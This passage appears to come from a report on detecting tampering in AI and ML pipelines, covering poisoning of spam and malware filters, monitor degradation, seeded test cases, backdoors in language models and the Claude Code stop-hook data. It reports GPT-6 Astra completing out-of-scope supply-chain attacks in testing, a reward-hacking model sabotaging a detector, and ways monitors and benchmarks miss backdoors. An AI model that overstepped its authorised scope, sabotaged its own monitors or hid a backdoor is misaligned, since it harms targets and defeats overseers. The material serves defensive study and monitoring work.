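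Security researchers have known about this weakness since at least 2009, when *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* examined detectors that learn what normal network traffic looks like and flag departures from it. An attacker can poison them in the same way as the industrial-plant detectors described earlier, but gradually, by slightly increasing the amount of unusual traffic before each retraining until the detector accepts a level it would once have flagged. This method became known as a "boiling frog" attack.

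Detectors that keep learning vary in how vulnerable they are to poisoning. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) tested a different type of detector, neural networks that monitor industrial control systems and continue to train on live data, and found it more robust.

The simplest defence, as with test scores, is to compare against a fixed reference, here a frozen stretch of past data. Legitimate changes will also move the count away from the reference, so someone has to approve a new one from time to time, ideally after checking why the old one no longer fits. A frozen reference also won't reveal tampering that began before the period it covers.

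### The Claude Code stop-hook counts

One of the most detailed complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 relied on a violation count. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip maker AMD, filed it on 2 April as issue 42796 on Claude Code's GitHub page, titled "Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates". According to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, the issue drew more than 2,200 reactions within days. TechRadar repeated the issue's count of "stop-hook violations", which rose from zero in early March to about 10 a day afterwards.

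Laurenzo filed the issue, but the data came from her collaborator Ben Vanik, who posted the full analysis as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026). Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) also credits the data analysis to him. Claude Opus 4.6, the model whose decline was in question, analysed logs of 6,852 sessions containing 234,760 tool calls and wrote the text. The analysis gives a total of 173 violations, but its five categories add up to 149, and its daily figures add up to 176 even though they cover only some of the projects.

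Anthropic's documentation defines a hook as a command that Claude Code runs automatically at a chosen point in its work. Vanik's hook ran whenever the agent was about to stop and return control to the user. It searched the agent's last message for about 50 phrases, such as "should I continue", "good stopping point" and "not caused by my". If it found one, it blocked the stop and prompted the agent to continue. It could fire at most once per turn, so the figure of 173 counts the turns in which it found a listed phrase.

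Some of those turns were probably false positives. The phrase list includes "existing bug", so a message reporting that the agent had fixed an existing bug would count as a violation. False positives would matter little if the same hook had been running all along, because they would have appeared before March too.

The zero before 8 March may mean only that nobody was counting, because the hook probably was not running all along. Vanik's report gives no installation date, but it describes the hook as unnecessary during the good weeks and says Vanik added each phrase after a specific incident. The behaviour did occur earlier. The report lists six occasions before 8 March, and 13 after, on which the user had to correct the agent for dodging responsibility. Searching the stored messages from February for the same 50 phrases would have given a proper baseline.

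The amount of use in each month is also uncertain. Vanik sent 5,608 prompts in February and 5,701 in March, but the number of requests to the model rose from 1,498 to 119,341. The report attributes much of this increase to poor work and repeated attempts, but acknowledges that Vanik also went from at most three simultaneous sessions to as many as ten or more. The February request count looks too low, because each prompt normally needs at least one request. Many of that month's records are probably missing, which makes it hard to work out a rate for either month.

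The daily counts were also far from Poisson. If days without an entry count as zero, the 18 days from 8 to 25 March had an average of 10 violations and a standard deviation of about 12, whereas a Poisson distribution with that average has a standard deviation of 3.2. An alarm set at 20 violations a day would have gone off on three of those days even if an average of 10 had been normal for years.

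Other figures in the report are better evidence, because Claude calculated them the same way for every period and divided them by a measure of the agent's activity. The agent read 6.6 files for every file edit between 30 January and 12 February, 2.8 between 13 February and 7 March, and 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. The share of edits made to files it had not recently read rose from 6% to 34%. A broader ratio of research actions to code changes also fell, from 8.7 to 2.8. The user interrupted the agent 0.9 times per 1,000 tool calls in the first period and 5.9 times in the last.

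These differences are much too large to be due to chance, though they could partly reflect a change in the work. Based on the report's percentages, there were about 80 edits a day in the first period and more than 900 in the last. Writing a lot of new code may require less reading per edit than repairing old code. The first period is also a weak baseline, because it has only about 1,200 edits and its weekly ratio fell from 21.8 to 5.2. The agent was probably working differently on these projects by March, but we can't tell from these figures how much of the difference came from the model.

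Reads per edit had already dropped to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the first of the three changes that Anthropic later blamed for the spring's problems, so those changes can't explain the early decline. A planned change might explain it. VibeCodeHQ reports that on 9 February Anthropic introduced "adaptive thinking", which lets the model decide how long to reason.

Vanik's report attributes the decline to shorter reasoning. It estimates that the typical length of the model's reasoning had fallen by 67% by late February, and it links the worst weeks to an update that hid the reasoning from users. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team disputed the second point, saying that the update changed only what users could see, not the reasoning itself. According to VibeCodeHQ, he accepted that adaptive thinking sometimes gave a turn too little reasoning. Laurenzo answered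 that changing the effort setting had not fixed the early stopping in her team's tests. An outside user with unusually complete logs could therefore establish that something had probably changed, but had to rely on the company to learn what it was.

### A rise between model versions

Violation rates can also jump without an attacker when a company replaces one model with another. On 28 September 2026, AISI published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it had tested before release in a simulated security exercise. The testers recorded how often each model completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the exercise's scope, slipping malicious code into software that other programs rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that this happened in 29.2% of runs for Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

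Both percentages would fit 48 runs per model, with 14 completed attacks by Astra and three by Sol. Even with so few runs, the gap would be about three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. GPT-5.5's result of zero does not show that it was safer than Sol, because a model with a true rate of 6% would complete no attacks in 48 runs about one time in 20.

Other differences between versions are within the noise. In earlier AISI cybersecurity tests reported by The Decoder, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and Sol in 12.6%. If the other two models had a similar number of runs, each difference has a standard error of about two percentage points. These figures are too noisy to show that the cheating rate fell and then rose.

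The size of Astra's jump also depends on AISI counting only completed supply-chain attacks. These take skill as well as willingness, so a weaker model that tried and failed would not appear in the 29.2%. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval. When AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still completed attacks on simulated internet targets, but only occasionally. The testers had switched off the filters that normally block this activity, and AISI warns that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

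OpenAI's own tests point in the opposite direction. OpenAI describes Astra in its safety overview as less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall, and in the system card as better at staying within its authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's figures for one test, in which Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. These results don't necessarily contradict AISI's, because the two organisations used different tasks and counted different actions. A model can overstep less often in general and still do so more often in one kind of exercise.

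A customer who moves from Sol to Astra therefore can't predict from published tests whether its own violation count should go up or down. The customer needs a new baseline, measured on its own tasks under its own rules. Collecting one takes weeks, and if someone tampers with the system during that time, the extra violations become part of the baseline.

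## Classifier degradation, and why a falling count can be bad news

A violation count includes only the violations that the monitoring software detects. In the coding-agent example, a more sensitive detector raised the daily count from 10 to 13, although the agent's behaviour hadn't changed. A less sensitive detector lowers the count, and readers may conclude that the agent has improved.

Detectors like this are often classifiers, models that sort items into categories such as "violation" and "no violation". Some classifiers, such as spam filters and malware scanners, block bad items. An attacker weakens them to get those items through or to make the classifier useless. Others measure the rest of the pipeline. For example, a safety monitor reads an AI agent's actions, and an automated judge grades a model's answers. An attacker who weakens one of these can hide tampering anywhere else in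 the pipeline.

### What the flagged share depends on

A classifier's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of bad items it flags, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of good items it flags by mistake. If the true rate is the share of all items that are bad, then:

flagged share = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

A hypothetical monitor checks 100,000 of an agent's actions each week. From one week to the next, the agent's violations double and the monitor's true-positive rate halves.

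| | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 1,000 (1%) | 2,000 (2%) |
| True-positive rate | 90% | 45% |
| Violations flagged | 900 | 900 |
| Violations missed | 100 | 1,100 |
| Innocent actions flagged (FPR 0.1%) | 99 | 98 |
| Total flags | 999 | 998 |

The flagged share stays at about 1.0%, so no control chart would signal a change, but the monitor misses 11 times as many violations as before. Checking the flagged actions by hand wouldn't reveal the problem either, because about 90% of them are real violations in both weeks. The evidence is in the 99,000 actions that the monitor didn't flag. If the true-positive rate had fallen to 30%, the number of flagged actions would have dropped to 698, which would have looked to a manager like a 30% improvement even though violations had doubled.

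The two changes could easily have one cause, so it needn't be a coincidence that they cancel out. Suppose someone tampers with the agent so that, in addition to 1,000 familiar violations, it commits 1,000 of a new kind that the monitor doesn't recognise. The monitor still flags 900 of the familiar violations but none of the new ones, so its true-positive rate falls from 90% to 45% even though nobody has changed the monitor.

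Rearranging the formula gives a correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen proposed in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (flagged share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

With the correct true-positive rate of 45%, the second week's figures give a true rate of (0.998% − 0.1%) / (45% − 0.1%), or 2.0%. An analyst who still uses last year's 90% gets 1.0%. That 1.0% may do more harm than the raw figure, because it appears to account for the monitor's errors. The flagged share depends on the true rate and both error rates, so an analyst can't calculate the true rate from that number alone without fresh information about the classifier.

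Automated judges have the same problem, usually with higher error rates. Suppose a model gets 20% of its answers wrong, and the judge catches 90% of the wrong answers and rejects 5% of the right ones. The judge then rejects 22% of all answers. If an update makes it more lenient, so that it catches only 70% of wrong answers, it rejects 18%. The model seems to have improved by four points, a bigger change than many of the regressions in the section on test scores. Correcting with the judge's old error rates makes the apparent improvement larger, because it gives an estimate of about 15% wrong answers when the true share is still 20%.

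### Attacks on spam and malware filters

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed that a little tampering can ruin SpamBayes, a popular open-source filter. SpamBayes scores every word by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail, then judges a new message by combining the scores of its most indicative words. The first attack used junk mail full of everyday words, as in the earlier spam-filter example. When the victim correctly labels this mail as spam and retrains the filter, the spam scores of those words rise.

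The researchers started with 10,000 training messages, half of them spam. They added 101 attack messages, each containing 90,000 common words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. The filter then misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. This attack raises the false-positive rate, so the number of blocked messages rises and users soon notice missing mail. The attack is also easy to spot by checking message length in the training data. When attack messages made up 2% of the training set, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail.

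A second attack aims to block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker guesses some of the words in the bid and sends the victim junk mail containing them. With 300 junk messages and 30% of the words guessed correctly, the filter's verdict changed on 60% of the 20 target messages. A company that loses one email this way will see no noticeable change in its blocked-mail count.

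Nelson and colleagues also tested a defence that measures the harm each training message does. It trains a small filter on 20 messages, trains it again with the suspect message added, and compares the two versions on 50 test messages, averaging the results over five runs. Every message from the broad attack reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A threshold between the two therefore caught all the attack messages without a false alarm, though this was a preliminary test with only 120 ordinary spam messages. The defence failed against the targeted attack because the message that attack was meant to block hadn't arrived yet and so couldn't be among the 50 test messages.

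Spammers have tried to mistrain much larger filters. In *Attacks against machine learning*, an account of his anti-abuse work at Google, Bursztein (2018) describes advanced spammer groups reporting huge numbers of spam messages to Gmail as "not spam", with at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. He doesn't say whether any of them weakened the filter, and his count leaves out any attempts that Google didn't notice.

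The Gmail attacks also corrupt a downstream signal. A "not spam" report normally means that the filter has blocked a legitimate message, so operators can use these reports to estimate the false-positive rate. An operator who believed a flood of fake reports would conclude that the filter was too strict and loosen it, which is what the spammers want. Bursztein recommends limiting how many training examples any one user can contribute.

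In at least one case, a rising count exposed the poisoning. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, dates the case to 2020 in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual increase in reports of one family of ransomware, which is malware that locks a victim's files until they pay. They found that someone had uploaded many samples within a short time to VirusTotal, a service antivirus companies use to share suspicious files.

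The samples contained equivalent text strings, their code was 74% to 98% similar, and they all had the same compile time. The researchers concluded that someone had used a tool called metame to generate mutated copies of one real piece of ransomware. Most of the copies wouldn't run, but several antivirus companies had started to classify them as that ransomware, and MITRE records that the copies had poisoned the data that models use to recognise the family.

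The researchers noticed the rise in reports, but they needed the files to show that it wasn't a real outbreak. The attacker made detection easier by uploading so many copies at once. Nobody has identified the attacker, and the catalogue lists no motive.

A classifier's true-positive rate can fall without anyone tampering with the classifier. Another entry in ATLAS describes an exercise by Palo Alto Networks, a security company, with a detector for the random-looking web addresses that networks of hijacked computers use to receive orders. The detector was more than 70% accurate on 16 of these networks. The researchers left the detector unchanged but inserted one extra string into the addresses, and the detection rate fell below 25% for all 16.

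### A detector that never worked properly

All these attacks weaken a classifier that used to work, so comparing its performance now with its performance earlier could reveal them. This comparison doesn't work if somebody sabotaged the classifier while building it, because it never performed better.

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well on its training tasks by cheating. The researchers asked a model that had learned to cheat to help build a detector for reward hacking. In some trials, it sabotaged the work and produced a less effective detector.

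Companies increasingly use AI agents to write monitoring code, and that code may then monitor the same model that wrote it. If a detector misses half of all violations from its first day, its baseline is also half the true count, so the flagged share never falls. The company can discover the problem only by testing the detector on violations it knows about from another source, ideally ones the model had no part in choosing.

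### Measuring the true-positive rate

Several methods can supply the fresh information the correction needs, and they differ in cost and in which kinds of degradation they can miss.

The simplest check is a fixed set of items with known answers. Bursztein calls this a "golden dataset" and advises requiring every new version of a classifier to pass it before launch. With 1,000 known violations, the measured true-positive rate has a standard error of about one percentage point. People have to label the set only once, but it gets out of date as new kinds of violation appear. If the items leak into the training data, the classifier may do well on them and badly on everything else. The set tests only the classifier, so the score doesn't change if a fault stops a third of the agent's actions from reaching the monitor.

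Seeded test cases avoid that last weakness. These are items with known answers that staff place in the normal flow of work, so they pass through the same software as everything else. Suppose the company plants 40 violations a week. A monitor with a true-positive rate of 90% should flag about 36 of them, and one with a rate of 45% about 18. If the company sets its alarm at 30 or fewer, a monitor still at 90% will trigger it by chance only about once in 200 weeks, and a monitor that has fallen to 45% will fail to trigger it about three times in 100,000. In the earlier example, the flagged share didn't change, but 40 planted items would almost certainly reveal the drop. If 1% of actions are violations, staff would have to check about 4,000 random actions to find 40 real ones.

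Forty seeds are too few to detect a small decline. If the monitor's true-positive rate fell from 90% to 80%, the alarm would go off in only about 27% of weeks, and the company would need about 150 seeds to raise that to 80%. Forty seeds also give only a rough estimate of the true violation rate. If the monitor catches 18 of them, its true-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 60%, which puts the true violation rate between about 1.5% and 3%.

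Seeds taken from last year's flagged violations are a poor test of the monitor. It caught every one of those, so it will probably score close to 100% on them even if it misses many others. Seeds must also look like ordinary work, since an attacker who can recognise them can make sure that the monitor always flags them. Staff have to keep the seeds from doing real damage and leave them out of the official count.

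Seeds of familiar kinds also wouldn't reveal that the agent had started committing a new kind of violation, because the monitor would still flag 36 of the 40 seeds. To find the new kind, people have to review real actions that the monitor did not flag.

About one unflagged action in 1,000 was a violation in the first week, and about one in 90 in the second. Reviewers who check 500 unflagged actions a week should normally find none or one before the change, and five or six after it. An alarm set at three or more violations would detect the change about 92% of the time and give a false alarm in about 1.5% of normal weeks. At two minutes an action, this checking takes about 17 hours a week, whereas seeds take almost no reviewing time once staff have written them. The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every violation they see, but people tend to miss rare items.

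Whichever method the company uses, it should calculate error rates separately for each kind of item. Overall accuracy is a particularly poor guide when violations are rare. In the example, the monitor correctly classifies 99.8% of actions in the first week and 98.8% in the second, so accuracy falls by only one percentage point when the true-positive rate halves. A monitor that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate in the second week.

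Another SpamBayes defence shows why the two kinds of error need separate figures. It reset the filter's thresholds after each round of training, to allow for the higher scores that the attack gave to every message. The filter then stopped marking legitimate mail as spam, but it marked almost all real spam as "unsure", even when attack messages made up only 1% of the training data. Someone who tracked only the errors on legitimate mail would have thought the defence had worked.

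Breaking the results down by type of violation helps for the same reason. Suppose the 40 seeds cover eight types, with five seeds each, and an attacker makes the monitor miss one type completely. The monitor should then catch about 31 or 32 of the 40, and an alarm set to go off at 30 or fewer would do so only about 27% of the time. An alarm set to go off when any type has two or fewer catches out of five would do so every time. It would also raise more false alarms, because a healthy monitor would trigger it for at least one of the eight types about 7% of the time.

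A company can also run a second monitor on the same actions and count how often the two disagree. Suppose the second monitor has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and its mistakes are independent of the first monitor's. In the first week they would disagree on about 380 of the 100,000 actions. If the first monitor then degrades as in the example and the second doesn't, they would disagree on nearly 1,300. Counting disagreements requires no labels, but people have to examine a sample of them to find out which monitor is wrong, and running a second monitor roughly doubles the compute needed for monitoring.

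It matters most that the monitors make mistakes independently. Two monitors built on the same base model, or trained on the same poisoned data, may miss the same violations and continue to agree. For companies that retrain often, Bursztein suggests a cheaper version of this check, running the new classifier alongside the old one on the same traffic before launch to see how much the results change. That would reveal a large poisoning attack between two versions, but to catch gradual poisoning the company would again need a fixed older version as its reference.

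None of these methods has much of a track record in live use with AI agents or automated judges. Naveed and colleagues found that the evidence for generative AI comes mostly from practitioners' articles and vendors' claims.

### Monitoring without labels

A hospital that predicts which patients will die within two weeks has to wait two weeks to find out whether it was right. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui et al., 2025) presents D3M, a method that looks for model failures without labels from live use. It is another form of the disagreement test, but all the predictions it compares come from one model.

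D3M works in three steps:

1. Engineers train the classifier so that its final layer represents a range of plausible settings instead of a single one. Drawing from this range produces many slightly different versions of the classifier.
2. They take a batch of normal data, let each version classify it, and record how often the most dissenting version disagrees with the main classifier. Repeating this with many batches shows how much disagreement is normal.
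3. In live use, the software does the same with each new batch. It raises an alarm if the disagreement is higher than in, say, 90% of the normal batches.

All the versions learned from the same data, so they should mostly agree on familiar items, but that data leaves more room for different answers on unfamiliar ones. An alarm at the 90% level should go off about 10% of the time when nothing has changed.

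The researchers first tested D3M on three tasks where they knew a change in the data had made the classifier worse. The table gives the share of batches in which D3M detected the problem, averaged over ten runs. The figures in brackets are for Detectron, an older disagreement method that needs the original training data and must train new models during live use.

| Task and change | 10 items per batch | 20 items | 50 items |
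|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, patients from other hospitals | 38% (24%) | 25% (57%) | 69% (82%) |
| Objects in small photos, newly collected photos | 40% (37%) | 45% (54%) | 74% (83%) |
| Cancer in lymph-node images, other hospitals' slides | 89% (97%) | 93% (100%) | 99% (96%) |

D3M did very well on the lymph-node images but was unreliable on heart disease. With 20 patients per batch, it detected the change only 25% of the time, compared with 10% for an alarm that went off at random. Its results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for batches of 50 patients. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that it is noisier than the other methods on small batches. Its advantage is that a hospital can use it without keeping sensitive patient records for the monitor.

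A good monitor also should not raise an alarm when the data change but the classifier still works. One test of this used records from general hospital wards and a model trained on patients admitted before 2018 to predict death within 14 days. The model's performance barely fell in later years, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. In another test, the model was trained on adults aged 18 to 52, and other age groups were then mixed in. Performance clearly dropped, and D3M and all its competitors detected the drop.

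The theory behind D3M assumes that the relation between inputs and right answers stays the same. If fraudsters start using listings that look exactly like honest ones, the inputs are familiar, so all the versions of the classifier agree on the wrong answer. The classifier also has to be good to begin with. If its alternative versions already disagree a lot on normal data, extra disagreement may not stand out. The researchers prove that D3M may then detect a decline hardly more often than it raises false alarms, however large the batch.

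The argument that a large rise in disagreement implies worse performance has a gap. The proof requires disagreement to rise by at least twice the sum of an error rate and an upper bound on how much the data have changed. That change is defined as the largest difference in any event's probability between the old data and the new. Disagreement between two versions is itself such an event, so its probability can't rise by more than the bound, and no real change can meet the condition. The claim therefore depends on the experiments.

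All of those experiments involved natural changes in data, not tampering. D3M might well detect an attacker who sends a classifier unusual inputs. It would probably do worse against someone who poisons the training data, because its alternative versions of the classifier learn from the same data. If the poisoned data trains the classifier to label a certain kind of malware as safe, the alternative versions will probably agree with it from the first normal batch onwards.

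## Compromises that leave the measured scores unchanged

The charts and tests in the last three sections can only detect tampering that changes a recorded number. Tampering may change none of these numbers because it doesn't affect the pipeline's behaviour, in which case the first of the five premises is false. Or it may change behaviour only on inputs that nobody tests, in which case the first premise is true but the second is false. Tampering can also affect only a small part of a test, so that the score combines the damage with the results from the rest of the test.

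### The dilution bound

A total score is a weighted average. If a share b of the test items belongs to one class, then:

total score = b × (score on that class) + (1 − b) × (score on everything else)

If tampering harms only that class, the total falls by b times the fall in the class score. The class score can fall by at most 100 percentage points, so the total can fall by at most b. This limit, the dilution bound, holds for any model and any method of attack.

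Suppose a test has 1,440 items, 39 of them in a rare class, and a classifier gets 87.6% of the items right, including all 39. If somebody tampers with it so that it gets only those 39 wrong, its overall score falls by 39/1,440, or 2.7 points. With no tampering, the difference between two runs on separate samples would have a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the fall is about 2.2 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a fall at least that large about one time in 70, and a busy team might dismiss it. The drop in the rare-class score, from 39 out of 39 to zero, would be much harder to dismiss.

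| Share of items that fail completely | Items out of 1,440 | Fall in standard errors | Items per version for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7% | 39 | 2.2 | 2,500 |
| 1% | 14 | 0.8 | 18,000 |
| 0.5% | 7 | 0.4 | 69,000 |

At 0.5%, the total score doesn't reveal the tampering, but the results on the seven items would. If the classifier normally gets 90% of such items right, it would fail all seven by chance only once in ten million tests.

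Running both versions on the same items helps with the larger class. If retraining also flips 8% of the other results, half in each direction, the loss of 39 items is about 3.2 standard errors by McNemar's test, while the loss of seven is only 0.6.

The b in the formula is the class's share of the test, which may differ from its share of real traffic or of the training data. If a team includes the same number of test examples for each of six classes, b is about 17% for each, and the total score can fall by up to 17 points when one class fails. But the total then no longer estimates how often the classifier is right in ordinary use.

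### Trucks that a classifier calls cars

*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) reports an attack of this kind on a classifier that identifies vehicles by sound. The data are about 9,600 recordings from road junctions in Melbourne, of which 84% are cars and 2.7% are trucks. Dahme relabelled 48 truck recordings in the training data (0.5% of the whole dataset) as cars. The retrained classifier labelled 95.7% of the trucks in the test set as cars, but its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

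There are several reasons to treat these figures with caution. Dahme, who works at a venture-capital firm, is the only author, and each figure averages just three training runs. He reports relabelling 192 truck recordings in the largest version of the attack, but also writes that the training set contained only about 182. With 48 wrong labels, about 134 correct ones would have remained, so it is surprising that the classifier almost entirely stopped recognising trucks.

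The unchanged accuracy is odd too. By Dahme's arithmetic, the attack should have lowered it by about 2.9 points. He calls this less than the normal variation between training runs, but doesn't report that variation. Perhaps the original classifier was already bad at recognising trucks. Dahme reports that it almost never called them cars, but not how often it called them trucks. If it mostly mistook them for buses, the attack mostly replaced one wrong answer with another, which would barely change accuracy. A program that always answered "car" would score about 84% on this data, so a score of 87.6% is weak evidence that the classifier could recognise anything else.

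The dilution bound, which Dahme also derives, doesn't depend on any of this. It proves that the fall in overall accuracy is small, but a large enough test can still detect it, so Dahme overstates the result when he calls attacks on rare classes "provably invisible" to overall accuracy. In the example above, 2,500 items would usually be enough for a class the size of trucks.

### Testing every slice

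A total score can hide damage to rare classes, so a team can score each class separately, as the previous section recommended for a monitor's error rates. The team can also score any other slice of the test, meaning a group of items that share a property, such as recordings made at night or questions in Spanish.

Suppose a team checks 200 slices at every release and flags any change that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. Even if nothing has changed, the team should expect about 10 false alarms (200 × 0.05). If an engineer needs half a day to look into each one, investigating them takes a week of work per release.

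A stricter threshold fixes this but makes the test less sensitive. Dividing 5% by the 200 slices gives a threshold of 0.025% per slice, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. A slice's score then has to move by about 3.7 standard errors, instead of two, to raise an alarm. With 39 items per version, a slice that normally scores 90% would have to lose about half its score for the test to catch the change 80% of the time. That is sensitive enough to reliably catch an attacker who disables a whole class, but not one who makes the classifier miss a quarter of the items in it.

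Retesting often works better. If the team collects fresh items for the 10 flagged slices and repeats the test, an average of only 0.5 false alarms will remain, while a class that has collapsed will fail again. However, fresh items are hardest to find for rare classes.

Nobody can test every slice, because the number of slices grows too quickly as properties are combined. If a team records 20 properties of each item, with five possible values for each, it has 100 slices defined by one property, 4,750 defined by two and 142,500 defined by three. Among 1,440 items, a three-property slice would contain about 12 on average, and many would contain fewer. An insider who knows which slices the team checks can choose a different one.

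### Damage in areas the test leaves out

A benchmark may not test the behaviour that an attacker changes, even when that behaviour is common in real use. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned some copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o on normal advice about real patients' notes and others on advice they had deliberately made harmful.

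| Behaviour on new patient notes | After normal advice | After harmful advice |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends vaccination | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| Recommends a dangerous drug combination | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| Recommends an MRI scan | 45.5% | 97.0% |

These changes needed no trigger, and a hospital that counted vaccine recommendations would have noticed the first one within a day. The researchers instead compared the models on three standard sets of medical exam and research questions and concluded that the harmful models performed as well as the normal ones.

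The model that over-recommended tests such as MRI scans scored slightly higher than its normal counterpart on all three benchmarks. But the vaccine model scored 69.9% on MedMCQA, against 73.6% for its normal counterpart, and the drug model scored 61.2% on PubMedQA, against 67.7%. Based on the standard errors that Yang and colleagues report, these two differences are about 3.7 and 3.1 standard errors, too large to put down to chance even after allowing for nine comparisons.

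Normal models fine-tuned for three different tasks scored 64.3%, 67.7% and 61.6% on PubMedQA, so the harmful drug model's 61.2% looks unremarkable unless it is compared with a normal model fine-tuned for the same task. The vaccine model stands out more on MedMCQA, where all three normal models scored above 72%.

Another approach is to check the answers a model gives in real use. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025) proposes comparing a model's output with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between medical concepts. This method doesn't need a test question about vaccines to have been written in advance. However, it can only check claims that the database covers, and it may miss a model that orders too many scans but never makes a false claim.

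### Why a backdoor escapes ordinary tests

If no test item contains a backdoor's trigger, b is zero and the dilution bound allows no fall in the score. Adding more such items or dividing them into slices doesn't help, because none of them contains the trigger.

Testers cannot practically find the trigger by guessing, because there are too many possibilities. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 words and word fragments, there are 10¹⁵ possible strings of three. Trying them all at a thousand a second would take about 30,000 years. A close guess may not help either, since a well-made backdoor responds only to the exact trigger.

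Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute have run the largest experiments on planting backdoors during a language model's initial training. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) examines how many poisoned documents an attacker needs. Earlier research had assumed that the attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

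Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a short trigger and then several hundred randomly chosen word fragments. The researchers wanted the model to write normally until it saw the trigger and then produce gibberish. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights), giving larger models proportionally more data, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. They also varied the amount of clean data for the two smaller sizes and trained three models for every combination, 72 in all.

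The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. They counted a rise of 50 after the trigger as a working backdoor, and all the models with 250 or more poisoned documents ended training with a rise of over 200.

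Of the two smaller attacks, only the one with 250 poisoned documents gives the model a working backdoor. The one with 100 is real tampering that achieves nothing, so the first premise is false in that case. Ordinary outputs don't show this important difference, because both models write normal text without the trigger.

To test the effect on benchmark scores, the researchers gave a separate model, Pythia, with 6.9 billion parameters, a backdoor that makes it switch from English to German. They then compared it with the original on eight standard benchmarks. The poisoned model scored higher on four, lower on three and the same on one, and no score moved by more than a point. Soon after the poisoning, it also sometimes switched languages in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger, but further training on clean data nearly eliminated these mistakes. A backdoor planted early in training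 is therefore harder to find by accident.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them, and the model still refused requests without the trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

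These results don't show that 250 web pages would compromise a commercial product, and Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't demonstrated a complete attack from poisoned web page to finished product. Gibberish and language switching are simple behaviours, and a backdoor that makes an agent steal files in particular circumstances may take many more examples. Commercial models also go through extensive further training before release. Continued training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, and in a limited test with small models, the backdoors from initial training were gone after fine-tuning.

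Earlier work is less reassuring about backdoors planted after initial training. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models with backdoors, which they called "sleeper agents". The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the behaviour persisted through standard safety training. Training on examples designed to provoke bad behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safe in tests but kept the backdoor. Souly and colleagues add that the backdoors were more persistent in larger models, and that Hubinger's team had planted them by fine-tuning, not during initial training.

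A clean copy for comparison is not enough to detect a compromised model if nobody knows which inputs to test. In *Who's the Evil Twin?*, Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025) set this up as a game between two teams. The first team trains two similar models, one only on harmless data and the other on data with a hidden harmful behaviour, so that they perform almost equally well on harmless inputs. The second team must identify the compromised model with little or no information about the behaviour.

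### Evaluation blindness

A hidden backdoor and a missing vaccine test both leave the scores unchanged, but they need very different remedies. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) offers a way to distinguish such cases. It defines a measurement as blind to a type of failure if the measurement gives the same readings for a failing system as for a healthy one, and no other signal in use reveals the problem. The blindness is structural if no calculation from the available signals would reveal the failure, and incidental if some calculation would but nobody has set it up.

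A team can fix incidental blindness by adding a monitor, but structural blindness requires a new source of information. Most of Bajaj's examples show incidental blindness, including the main one, which Bajaj calls structural.

That example is a bug in TRL, a widely used open-source library for training language models. The software should have applied a correction to each word fragment, based on the ratio of the probabilities that two versions of the model assigned to it. Under one setting, it used an average over the whole answer instead. The usual training charts looked healthy, and a contributor found the bug only by comparing the code with a published specification. Bajaj argues that no measurement during training could have revealed it without that specification. But the paper's summary of its cases also lists an audit of the individual ratios as a way to detect the bug, and the training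 software already had the data to calculate them, so the blindness is incidental by the paper's definition.

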